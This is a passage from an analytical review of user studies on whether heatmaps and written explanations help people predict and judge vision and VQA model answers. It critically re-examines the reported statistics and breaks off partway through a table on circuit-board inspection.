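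The ideal map may have helped people describe the models, but the evidence is weak. Five of the 12 participants who saw it noticed that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. For blurring, four of the 12 with the ideal map described the model's main habit, compared with five of the six without maps. The share was also lower with the other maps than with none.

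Better maps alone may therefore not be enough, because people also have to learn what the highlighting means. Im and colleagues suggest that their participants may have needed more examples. Giving one group the ideal map together with its rules would have tested more directly whether participants had trouble interpreting it.

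## Text against heatmaps in a collaborative guessing game

If people struggle to learn what a heatmap's highlighting means, an explanation in words might help them more. *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tested both in a game where a person and a VQA model work together to find a secret photo. Players won more often when they saw related question-answer pairs, but hardly more often when they saw heatmaps. The study's heatmaps were attention maps, not Grad-CAM maps.

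### An earlier game without explanations

The game builds on GuessWhich, which *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) introduced to measure team performance. The player reads a one-sentence description of a secret photo, asks a program called ALICE nine questions about it, and then clicks on photos in a set of similar ones until they find it. Fewer clicks mean better team performance.

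The researchers compared two versions of ALICE over 560 games. One was trained to imitate people's answers. The other was also trained with a program that asked the questions, which made the two programs much better at finding photos together. Human players' results did not differ significantly between the versions: they needed 6.86 guesses on average with the first and 7.19 with the second (p = 0.44).

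Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress between two AI systems may not carry over to teams with people. But in their own results, the two versions of ALICE also did about equally well when the same program asked the questions (5.6 and 5.3 guesses with one questioner, 4.7 each with another). This suggests a simpler explanation, that most of the earlier progress came from the program asking better questions. That improvement was absent when a person asked them.

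The team limited each person to ten games, because players might do better just from getting to know ALICE. Ray's players played about twice as many.

### How the game works

In Ray's version, ExAG, the model gets a secret photo drawn at random from a pool of 1,500, and the player sees it among others that look similar. The player types any question about the secret photo, and the model answers from a list of 3,000 answers. In the controlled version, the player starts with ten points and loses one for each question. A correct guess earns the remaining points, and a wrong guess earns nothing.

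The team used three types of explanation:

- Attention maps come in two kinds, one that covers the photo with a smooth heatmap and one that highlights whole objects.
- A list of objects and scenes shows what the model detected in the photo, limited to the words closest in meaning to its answer.
- Related question-answer pairs use five questions from a standard VQA dataset. The team left out questions that shared many words with the player's, so that the five would not just be paraphrases.

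One game illustrated in the paper has five photos of bathrooms, and the model's answer points to a toilet. The fourth photo shows the most prominent toilet, so a player without explanations would probably choose it. But the explanations suggest that the model also detects a toilet in the fifth photo, probably by mistaking the sink or bathtub for one. The player can then ask "is there a sink?" and choose the fifth photo, which is correct.

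This is knowledge prediction in reverse. The player has to work out which photo would have led the model to give that answer:

P(photo | answer) ∝ P(answer | photo) × P(photo)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player thinks the model would report a toilet 90% of the time for the fourth photo and 10% of the time for each of the others. All five photos are equally likely at the start, so the fourth now has a probability of 0.9/1.3, or 69%. If an explanation convinces her that the model would also report a toilet 90% of the time for the fifth photo, each of the two has a probability of 0.9/2.1, or 43%. Guessing now would earn her 9 × 0.43, or about 3.9 points on average. If a second question raised her confidence to 80%, she could expect 8 × 0.8, or 6.4 points. The explanation helps by making her less sure, so she can see that another question is worth the point she loses by asking it.

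### When players chose their own explanations

In the first version of the game, about 60 people in six teams competed for a cash prize. They searched among 20 photos and could spend two extra points per question to see explanations. Across 206 games, players won 47% of the games where they used explanations at least once and 28% of the games where they never did (p = 0.019).

The players decided when to buy explanations, so the games with and without them may differ in other ways. One difference is experience. Players used explanations in 63 of the first 103 games and 94 of the last 103. The first half, when people were still new to the model, therefore included 82% of the games without explanations but only 40% of the games with them. More determined players may also have been more likely to buy explanations.

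In this version too, the explanations gave players more information per point than asking questions did. Players gave up two points to see the model's answers to five more questions about the secret photo and a list of the objects in it, whereas asking five questions themselves would have lost them five points. Even a player who learnt nothing about when to trust the model could use these extra clues, so the 19-point difference is poor evidence that explanations help people understand the model. Ray and colleagues recognised this problem and changed the game.

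### When the researchers assigned the explanations

In the controlled version, 69 online workers played 1,469 games with five photos each. Each worker saw attention maps, related question-answer pairs, both or neither, and this stayed the same across their games. The explanations now covered all five photos, so they no longer revealed facts about the secret one. To use them, a player had to judge which photo's explanation best fitted the model's answer.

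Workers played in sessions of five games. The first session had no explanations, the second had the assigned type, and later sessions kept alternating. The table shows each group's win rates with and without explanations, along with the improvement the paper reports.

| Explanation | With it | Same group without it | Difference in points | Improvement in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.67% | 64.92% | 1.75 | 5.52 |
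| Related question-answer pairs | 71.48% | 64.54% | 6.94 | 10.33 |
| Both | 69.03% | 63.25% | 5.78 | 7.88 |

The paper's improvements are larger because they are measured from a different baseline, the 61.15% win rate of all workers in their first five games. That includes the group that never saw explanations. Without that group, the rate is 63.85%. Nobody had seen an explanation at that point, so the group without explanations started out weaker, through chance or lesser skill. Including it lowers the baseline and makes every explanation look better. The comparison within each group is fairer, and by that measure attention maps added less than two percentage points.

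Even the fairer comparison is flawed because each group played its games with explanations later, on average, than its games without them. But practice doesn't seem to have mattered much. Workers in the three groups with explanations won 63.85% of their first five games and 64.3% of all their games without explanations.

Scores were higher with explanations mainly because players won more often, though Ray and colleagues also take them as a sign that players needed fewer questions. If lost games count as zero in the average, workers earned about 9.5 points per win with related question-answer pairs and 9.3 without. These figures are odd, because a player who loses a point for every question can keep at most nine after asking one, and guessing without a question would succeed only one time in five. Perhaps the first question didn't reduce the score. In any case, most wins must have taken very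 few questions.

### How certain is the advantage of text?

The paper reports p = 0.0019 for related question-answer pairs, 0.03 for both explanations together and 0.1 for attention maps. It names the z-test for proportions as its test for the free-choice game, but it names no test for the controlled game and doesn't mention adjusting for repeated play by the same workers, who averaged 21 games each.

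The published p-value for text, 0.0019, is too small to have come from a z-test of the difference within the group. Even if all 1,469 games had belonged to that group, half with explanations and half without, a difference between 71.48% and 64.54% would give p ≈ 0.004. The published value must come from another comparison, perhaps the one with the lower baseline, or from another kind of test.

A rough calculation gives a better idea of the uncertainty. The paper doesn't state how many games each group played. If the four groups were equally large, each played about 367 games, and about 184 of these had explanations in the three groups that received them. The standard error of the improvement from text is then

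√(0.7148 × 0.2852/184 + 0.6454 × 0.3546/184) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. This gives a 95% interval of about −3 to 16 points for related question-answer pairs and −8 to 11 for attention maps. The true effect of text could be large, but on these assumptions the data would also fit no effect at all.

The calculation treats every game as independent. This may slightly overstate the uncertainty here, because the same people played with and without explanations, and a good player raises both win rates. In comparisons between different groups, it understates the uncertainty, because twenty games by one skilled player provide less evidence about an explanation than one game by each of twenty players. Comparing each player's win rates with and without explanations would have avoided both problems.

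The paper also doesn't test text directly against maps. One result was significant and the other was not, but this doesn't establish that the two explanations differ. The difference between the two improvements is about 5 points (6.94 − 1.75), and by the same rough calculation, its 95% interval runs from about −8 to 19 points. The study is a reason to expect more from related question-answer pairs than from attention maps, but it is far from showing which is better.

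Players who saw both the text and the heatmaps won slightly less often than players who saw only the text. The gap is small and the two groups were different people, so the maps may not have caused it. Still, the result gives no evidence that maps add anything to text.

### Good explanations and bad ones

After each answer, players rated how helpful the explanation was, from "completely confusing" to "helping a lot". They won significantly more often in games where they gave the top rating than in games without explanations. In games where they gave lower ratings, they won about as often as without explanations, or somewhat less often. The improvement was largest for highly rated text and only slight for highly rated attention maps.

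Players gave these ratings before they learnt whether they had won, so the result could not have influenced the ratings. But players who were already fairly sure of the photo may have rated the explanation as helpful for that reason, and they were also more likely to win. Easy games are a less likely cause of the link between high ratings and winning, because players rated explanations as more helpful when the photos were harder to tell apart.

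The team also asked other workers to judge whether the explanations for the secret photo were correct. The win rate improved substantially when related question-answer pairs were rated at least "mostly on-point". With attention maps, or with both types of explanation together, the win rate did not rise when the explanations were correct, and it dropped severely when they were incorrect.

Ray and colleagues conclude that bad explanations can harm performance. This is plausible, but incorrect explanations tended to accompany incorrect answers, and a wrong answer about the secret photo makes the game harder with or without an explanation. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show good and bad explanations for the same answer.

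Without explanations, players did much worse in games where the model's answers were mostly wrong. With both types of explanation, they won these games significantly more often if at least one explanation was correct, but neither type had this effect by itself.

Players with explanations also stopped after a single wrong answer in strikingly few games. The team suggests that the explanations made players suspicious and led them to ask more questions. That would be a benefit, and it happens in the bathroom game. But players who ask more questions also see more explanations, so they are more likely to see at least one good one. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra questions instead of the correct explanation.

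### Why text might work better

Ray and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage of text. First, the correctness of the related question-answer pairs was a better guide to whether the model's answer was right, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.33 for attention maps. This difference is too small to explain much, since the two correlations account for about 14% and 11% of the variation. Second, they say people find text easier to take in than heatmaps. This fits the trouble people have had with heatmaps in other experiments, but the team did not measure it.

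Another possible reason is that related question-answer pairs contain a different kind of information from most text explanations. They are samples of the model's behaviour, such as answering "yes" to "Is there a bathtub?" about one photo and "no" about the next. A free-text explanation gives a reason, which can be wrong about the model in a way that a sample can't. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that the explanations in a chatbot's reply describe why the answer is correct, which need not be why the model gave it.

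Samples also let a player check whether the model's answers are consistent. If it counts five people in a photo but answers that there is no group, at least one answer is probably wrong. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) automates this kind of check by asking a model up to five rephrasings of the same question and using the agreement among its answers to find unreliable ones. With BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022, many answers that stayed the same across all rephrasings had low confidence scores, so consistency provides information that confidence does not.

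People can use such contradictions too, at least when they are easy to see. Kim and colleagues gave 308 participants difficult, text-only factual questions with answers written by ChatGPT in 2024. Participants accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. In one explanation, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

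Related question-answer pairs may therefore have helped for the same reason as familiarisation, which raised knowledge prediction by about 30 points in the Vicki experiment. Both let people watch what the model does. With five pairs for each of five photos, a player in the controlled game could see 25 of the model's answers after one question and 50 after two. Ray and colleagues did not test this inference, and their results only partly support it. People who practised on Vicki could apply what they had learnt to new photos. Workers who saw related question-answer pairs won 65.45% of their first five games and 64.54% of all their games without explanations, so there is no sign that they kept an advantage without the pairs. The pairs may have helped them more with the photos on the screen than with understanding the model in general.

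Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by first giving half the players 50 examples with feedback. If related question-answer pairs mainly reveal the model's general habits, they should help the practised players less. If they mainly show how the model interprets each photo, practised players should gain about as much as newcomers. The result would matter for current vision-language models, which may have fewer habits to learn, though a player could still ask them similar questions about the same photo.

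A newer study compared heatmaps with text that gave reasons for an AI system's answer, and the text had no clear advantage. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to solve visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. One group of 20 worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw the AI system's answer. One of these four groups saw only the answer. The other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap made by covering parts of the puzzle, or the probability of each option.

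People solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with help, with no significant differences between the four kinds of help. When the system was wrong, people with the written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of the four groups, though this difference could also be chance (p = 0.055). With 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either text or heatmaps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, supplied the heatmaps. The groups therefore saw wrong answers from different systems, and some may have been easier to reject than others.

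## Can text explanations show when a model is wrong?

People who use a model may not need to predict its exact answer, as long as they can tell whether to believe it. Some researchers test this with failure prediction, while others show people the model's answer and ask whether it is right. People can judge a visible answer more easily when they also see the image, so they may score well with little help from the explanation. Hiding the answer prevents this, but only if the explanation doesn't reveal it.

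### When the explanation reveals the answer

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced PJ-X, a VQA model that writes a sentence to justify its answer and highlights the evidence with an attention map. A second version names the activity in a photo, such as mowing a lawn. Both versions choose an answer first, and then a separate part of the model produces the map and the sentence to suit that answer.

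The team tested the explanations by asking people whether the model had been right. Participants saw the photo, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. The model was right half the time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Questions about photos | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text from a version without the attention map | 61.5% | 76.5% |
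| Version trained on general image descriptions | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Full PJ-X, with text and map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

These scores are less impressive than they look because participants knew the correct answer, which people who need a model's answer usually don't. When PJ-X answered "no" to "Is the water calm?", it wrote that there were waves and foam. Someone who reads this and knows that the correct answer is "yes" can tell that the model was wrong without understanding how it works. PJ-X's explanations also supported its wrong answers. When it mistook another activity for vacuuming, it highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and gave a written justification for "vacuuming".

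The table also can't show how much the map helped, because PJ-X uses the map to write its sentences, so removing the map changed the text too. Judges rated 45.1% of the full model's sentences about photo questions as at least as good as a person's, compared with 40.1% for the version without the map.

Park and colleagues give no sample size for this test. All eight percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit 200 judgements per condition. If so, for questions about photos, the full model's 8.5-point advantage over text alone has a 95% interval of about −1 to 18 points. The 25-point benefit of text for activities is far too large to be chance, but it may come mostly from people working out the model's answer from the text.

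### A benefit on the model's errors

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) set a harder test in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, hiding both the model's answer and the correct one until people had made their prediction. Ninety participants made 10,513 predictions about a 2017 VQA model. After each one, they saw the correct answer and the model's five most likely answers, so everyone gradually became familiar with the model.

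The team divided participants into six groups of 15. One group never saw explanations. Three groups each saw a different kind of attention map: ordinary maps, maps that covered whole objects, or maps that participants could redraw to see how the model's answer changed. A fifth group saw text together with boxes around important objects and a diagram of how the objects were related. The last group saw every type of explanation.

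The groups with explanations predicted more accurately overall than the group without them (p = 0.0001). The improvement was significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). The group that saw every type of explanation gained no further benefit, and in interviews some of its participants described too much information or explanations that conflicted with each other. Overload is a reasonable explanation for the lack of further benefit, but the result doesn't show that the extra types did harm.

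The study can't isolate the effect of text, because no group saw text alone. The text consisted of human-written descriptions, which software displayed for the objects in the regions that the attention map highlighted. This makes it closer to a heatmap in words than to a free-text explanation, in which the model gives its own reason.

Participants with explanations may also have done better because they worked more slowly. In sessions of up to an hour, people who saw no explanations made about 275 predictions each, and those who saw every type of explanation made about 56. If everyone used the full hour, that is about 13 seconds per prediction compared with 64. People who saw explanations also had to rate them before predicting, which may have made them think harder about the question. The team's statistical test also counts predictions rather than people, so with only 15 people per group,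 the p-values are probably too small.

People who rated an explanation as more helpful made better predictions when the model was right, but worse ones when it was wrong. Confidence didn't reliably indicate accuracy either, since the people who could redraw the map were more confident than the other groups with explanations but less accurate.

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attention maps help people predict if a transformer-based VQA model will be right. Participants again did not see the model's answer. They predicted correctly 57.18% of the time without the maps and 56.87% of the time with them.

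The team then compared the maps with records of where people look when they answer the same questions. Participants expected a right answer more often when the model's map resembled the human one. This rule didn't work, because the average rank correlation between the two maps was almost the same when the model was right (0.32) as when it was wrong (0.31). For instance, when the model called a dump truck a "pickup", its map highlighted the truck, which is where a person would look.

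Ray and colleagues' solution was an error map. They trained a second network to predict when the VQA model would fail, then used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions that contributed to a prediction of failure. They report that error maps and improved attention maps together made people about 30% better at predicting whether the model would be right. But an error map is a warning from the second network, which also produces a probability of failure. Showing people that number might work just as well.

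### Why a model can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer

A written explanation can mislead people in the same way as a map that highlights the truck. It may match the reason a person would give but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A current vision-language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given the image, the question and everything written so far. If it has already answered, it continues with words that suit the answer. Because the explanation comes after the answer, it can't have caused it, and nothing in the process compares the explanation with the calculation that produced the answer.

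A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. The answer may then depend on the text, but the text can still leave out something that influenced both, such as a tendency learned in training.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) distinguish three qualities of explanations in *Fool Me Once?*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, faithful if it reflects the model's real reasoning, and correct if the facts in it are true. Suppose a model answers "10:10" for most clocks regardless of where the hands point, and explains that the short hand points to the ten and the long hand to the two. If the clock reads 4:20, the explanation is plausible but neither correct nor faithful. If the clock reads 10:10, the explanation is correct but still unfaithful, and someone who believes it will expect the model to read the next clock correctly too.

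### Doctors with text, heatmaps or both

Kayser and colleagues tested text and heatmap explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present.

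Each participant saw 20 cases with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The team presented these as four different systems, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions, and the team chose cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time. A language component trained on sentences from radiology reports generated the explanations. Like PJ-X, it received the finding first and then generated a reason for it.

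Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than people with maps and 7.3 points less than people with both. People with text alone agreed with the system 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Text did the most harm when the explanation was relatively correct but the system's suggestion was wrong. People were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system than when they saw no explanation. In one such case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists gave its explanations high ratings. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, people with text did 6.6 points better than people with maps,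 apparently because they followed the text anyway. Text seems to have made people more likely to agree with the system without helping them judge when they should.

Text and maps together worked best when a right suggestion came with a good explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. In the other cases, accuracy with both fell by 3.9 points, though this could be chance (p = 0.06). A doctor can't know in advance which kind of case she has, so the combination is promising but not reliably safe. These comparisons are also before correction for multiple testing. Participants used the system in a single online session, so we can't tell how people would treat it after months of use.

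Participants still liked the text best. On average, they ranked maps last, below having no explanation, and they thought the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. The 2026 puzzle study found signs of the same over-reliance on text, but the effect was not statistically significant.

### Checking the explanation for someone who can't see the image

A doctor can compare a model's explanation with the X-ray, but a blind person who asks about a photo can't. Participants in *Believing without Seeing* couldn't either, since they saw a vision-language model's answer and explanation but not the image. The researchers showed some of them scores for the explanation's quality.

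In one of the paper's examples, the question is what time of day a photo shows. The model answers "noon" and explains that the building has a clock and that the shadows suggest the sun is at its highest. The correct answer is "afternoon". The explanation sounds reasonable, but it leaves out the time on the clock.

The first score, visual fidelity, measures whether the explanation matches the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details and answers them by looking at the image:

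visual fidelity = details confirmed / details checked

The second score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. The researchers remove the answers from the text and use another model to estimate how strongly the rest supports each option:

contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all the answers

In the example, half of the details are confirmed, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. Contrastiveness is therefore 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, a clear sign that the model's answer may be wrong.

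The researchers first checked whether such scores differ between right and wrong answers, using LLaVA-v1.5-7B (2023), Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) and GPT-4o (2024). On everyday multiple-choice questions, the product of the two scores averaged 0.30 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A score for how well the explanation fitted common sense averaged only 0.03 higher, so how reasonable an explanation sounded was almost no guide to whether the answer was right. On photos taken by blind and low-vision people, the users who need the scores most, the product averaged just 0.06 higher for right answers, and for GPT-4o it was lower. The researchers blame this mainly on an answer key that rejects valid answers.

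In the user study, 30 participants per condition made 300 judgements on each of two sets of questions. On the multiple-choice questions, adding the product to the explanation raised user accuracy by 11.1 points, and lowered over-reliance by 15.4 points and under-reliance by 5.3. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the gain in accuracy would be about 3 to 19 points. Part of the gain may come from leaving out "unsure" replies, because a low score could raise measured accuracy just by leading more people to answer "unsure".

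People responded to the information in the score, not just to seeing a number. Random scores didn't bring the same benefit, and changing the label on the real scores made little difference.

These results don't show that explanations help, because the comparison group also saw the explanation. The benefit came from having a model look at the image again, and that model can make mistakes too. Visual fidelity also doesn't measure faithfulness. A model that answers "10:10" out of habit but describes the hands correctly would get a full score for visual fidelity.

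### An explanation that the model has to use

Building a model so that its answer depends on its explanation can make the explanation more faithful. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to questions about scanned documents. Its system, CoExVQA, makes a heatmap of the relevant parts of the page, draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and then reads the answer only from inside that box. These visual explanations are an alternative to a written reason that the model adds after answering.

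Seventeen people, 11 of them students, each judged 12 examples. In the first six, they saw the document, the explanations and the system's answer. They accepted 88% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones. In the other six, the researchers hid the answer and asked participants to find it using the explanations. Participants found the correct answer 88% of the time when the system had been right and 15% when it had been wrong. Their average confidence also dropped, from 6.4 out of 7 to 3.4.

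Indrehus and colleagues conclude that people can use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The study can't establish this, because nobody did the task without explanations. Participants could see the page, so many could probably have checked a visible answer by reading it. The second part comes closer to testing the explanation, but it measures whether people find the correct answer, not whether they can predict the system's answer. Each part had only two wrong predictions, so the 9% is about three acceptances in 34 judgements.

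The design lowers CoExVQA's scores. On one standard set of document questions, it scored 0.43 on a measure that gives partial credit for near matches, while Pix2Struct, the 2023 model it builds on, scored 0.77 without the restriction. The gap was smaller on a larger set, with 0.78 for CoExVQA and 0.92 for Pix2Struct.

### Language models in place of people

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model in place of the person who makes the predictions. The language model reads a description of the task and some examples of another model's answers, with or without explanations. It then predicts that model's answers to new inputs, which come without explanations. If the explanations in the examples raise its score, researchers count them as useful.

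Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the stand-ins may hardly use the explanations. The stand-ins had to predict the answers of text classifiers, such as one that sorted short biographies by profession. The explanations tested were lists of important words, written reasons and descriptions of the concepts that a model had learnt. They brought only small gains with three of the four stand-ins (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4), while Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern.

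The stand-ins seem to have classified the texts themselves. For film reviews, they gave the correct label nearly every time, whatever examples or explanations they were shown. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a stand-in that always gave the correct label would score 50%. With only the task description and class names, and none of the classifier's answers, stand-ins scored above 70% on several datasets. They therefore matched more than 40% of the classifier's errors, probably because the same texts were hard for both.

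This resembles the experiment in which people gave their own answer instead of the one a strange BERT model would give. Directly telling the stand-ins to imitate the classifier didn't solve the problem and generally lowered their scores.

An earlier version of the test replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this. The stand-in then has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed the weakness of this approach with a deliberately useless explanation that only named the class, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every other concept-based explanation, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. An explanation could also score well on PJ-X's test by revealing the answer.

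Explanations most clearly helped the stand-ins on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, where a stand-in can't easily find the label by itself. The experiments covered only text and used stand-ins of up to 15 billion parameters that didn't reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations. For now, a high score from a stand-in is weak evidence that an explanation would help a person, though an explanation that gives a stand-in only a small gain could still help a person.

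### Which kinds of text help

Text is most likely to help people catch errors when it contains something they can check, such as the related question-answer pairs that seemed to help in the guessing game, or the contradictions in ChatGPT's explanations.

*Believing without Seeing* suggests that how a check is presented also matters. Participants who read which details the second model had and hadn't confirmed did at least as well as those who saw the visual fidelity score. But participants who read a list of other answers that the explanation also supported did worse than those who saw the contrastiveness score. A reader can see from the unconfirmed details what may be false, but she has to decide for herself how seriously to take each alternative answer.

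Text that gives a single fluent reason for the model's answer is the most likely to increase agreement with a wrong answer. The chest X-ray study suggests that this is especially true when the explanation's details are correct and only its conclusion is wrong. Checking such an explanation against the image doesn't help much, because little in it is false. Readers have to ask whether the same details would fit another diagnosis, which is harder for the people who most need the system's advice.

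## Does predicting the model better lead to better decisions?

To improve team performance by making a model more predictable, a heatmap has to help the user predict the model's errors. The user then has to accept answers that are probably right and reject those that are probably wrong. What she does after rejecting an answer also has to work out better, on average, than accepting it.

### How each step can fail

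Suppose a birdwatcher uses a model to name the birds in 100 photos, and the model gets 80 right. Without heatmaps, she accepts every answer, so she also gets 80 right. On her own, she would name 70% of the birds correctly, both in the photos the model gets right and in those it gets wrong.

With heatmaps, she rejects 12 of the model's 20 wrong answers, but also 8 of its right ones. She replaces these 20 answers with her own. If her own answers are right with probability q, the team's score is

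score = 72 + 20q

With q = 0.7, the team gets 86 right. The same heatmaps would lower the score if q were below 0.4.

| What happens with the heatmaps | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| She spots errors, rejects those answers and knows the birds | 72 + 0.7 × 20 = 86 |
| She can't spot errors, so the 20 answers she rejects are random | 64 + 0.7 × 20 = 78 |
| She spots errors but accepts every answer anyway | 80 |
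| She spots errors and rejects those answers, but names only 20% of birds correctly | 72 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 |

Spotting errors is more useful when there are only two possible answers. If the question is whether each photo shows a heron, rejecting a wrong "yes" gives the right answer. She would then score 72 + 12 = 84, even if she couldn't name any of the birds.

A heatmap can also help a person make a better decision without helping her predict the model's answer. For example, it can draw her attention to a bird hidden among leaves, which she can then name herself.

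### The AI's help and the explanation's help

An experiment that compares people working alone with people who have both an AI's answer and an explanation can't show which of the two helped. Separating them requires a group that sees the answer without the explanation:

gain from the AI = accuracy with its answer − accuracy alone

gain from the explanation = accuracy with both − accuracy with the answer only

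Guo and colleagues call the second difference the behavioural value of an explanation. The AI's own accuracy matters too, because a team that is less accurate than the AI would do better by accepting all of the AI's answers.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 102 people whether the fat content of meals in photos was above a given percentage. People working alone were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68% with a simulated AI's recommendation, and to 74% when the recommendation came with an explanation, either photos of similar meals or a list of ingredients. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so even people who saw explanations did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation.

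The 6-point gain is also less certain than its p-value of 0.02 indicates, because the test treated each of over 2,000 answers as a separate data point, although they came from 84 people. However, the team repeated the experiment and found the same main results.

### When maps made no difference

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photos of their faces. Some groups also saw the age predicted by a Wide ResNet, an image network from 2016. Three of these groups saw a saliency map as well. One group's map came from the same network, another's came from a network trained to rely on the background, and the third's was a random map that highlighted an area near the edge of the photo.

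| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the network's own map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the map from the background network | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the prediction reduced people's error by more than a year and a half, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. Given the published margins of error, the network's own map could have reduced the error by as much as about 1.2 years or increased it by as much as about 0.4. A group that saw the prediction presented as advice from a teammate called Pat also had an average error of 8.0 years.

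Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's age guesses were to the model's predictions. Random maps did not significantly reduce trust, even when the prediction was inaccurate. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 on average for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the network's own maps. Some noticed that the maps were odd but followed the prediction because the age sounded plausible. A map, whether good or bad, won't make people who judge a model by its answers more selective about when to rely on it.

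In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested Grad-CAM on a more common task, deciding whether a model's label is right. Their 320 lay participants saw a photo, the label ResNet-34 (2015) gave it, and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training photos with that label.

| What people saw with the label | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
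|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and three similar photos | 76.08% | 57.20% |

With about 32 people per group, the 95% interval for Grad-CAM's effect on ImageNet is roughly −4 to 4 points, which rules out a large benefit in this setting. Similar photos helped significantly more than Grad-CAM on ImageNet. If the network labels a bee eater "lorikeet", for example, three photos of lorikeets make the mistake easy to see. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with similar photos than with confidence alone, because breeds that the network confuses also look alike to most people.

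These scores come from a set in which two thirds of the labels were wrong, with half of those errors occurring because the team had altered the photos to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score on dog breeds.

The team therefore also estimated scores for unaltered photos, weighting easy and hard cases by how often they occur. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.79% of the time. People with the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement over the automatic rule to the heatmaps. But one of the three kinds of heatmap marked the most prominent object without using ResNet-34, and people with it also beat the rule by at least 6 points. At least part of the benefit may therefore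 not come from explaining the network.

On unaltered dog photos, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule. They could accept or reject a label without naming the right breed, but they didn't know enough about dogs to tell which labels were wrong. Heatmaps that highlighted the dog's body didn't give them that knowledge.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Heatmaps improved decisions in two experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. They all saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. In the other experiment,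 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They all saw an AI score, and some also saw a heatmap.

The main measure was balanced accuracy. For the boards, this is the average of the percentage of defective boards that people rejected and the percentage of faultless boards that they approved. For the X-rays, it is the average of people's accuracy on X-rays with lesions and their accuracy on X-rays without them.

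| | AI alone | People with the score | People with the score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards: balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Boards: defects found | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
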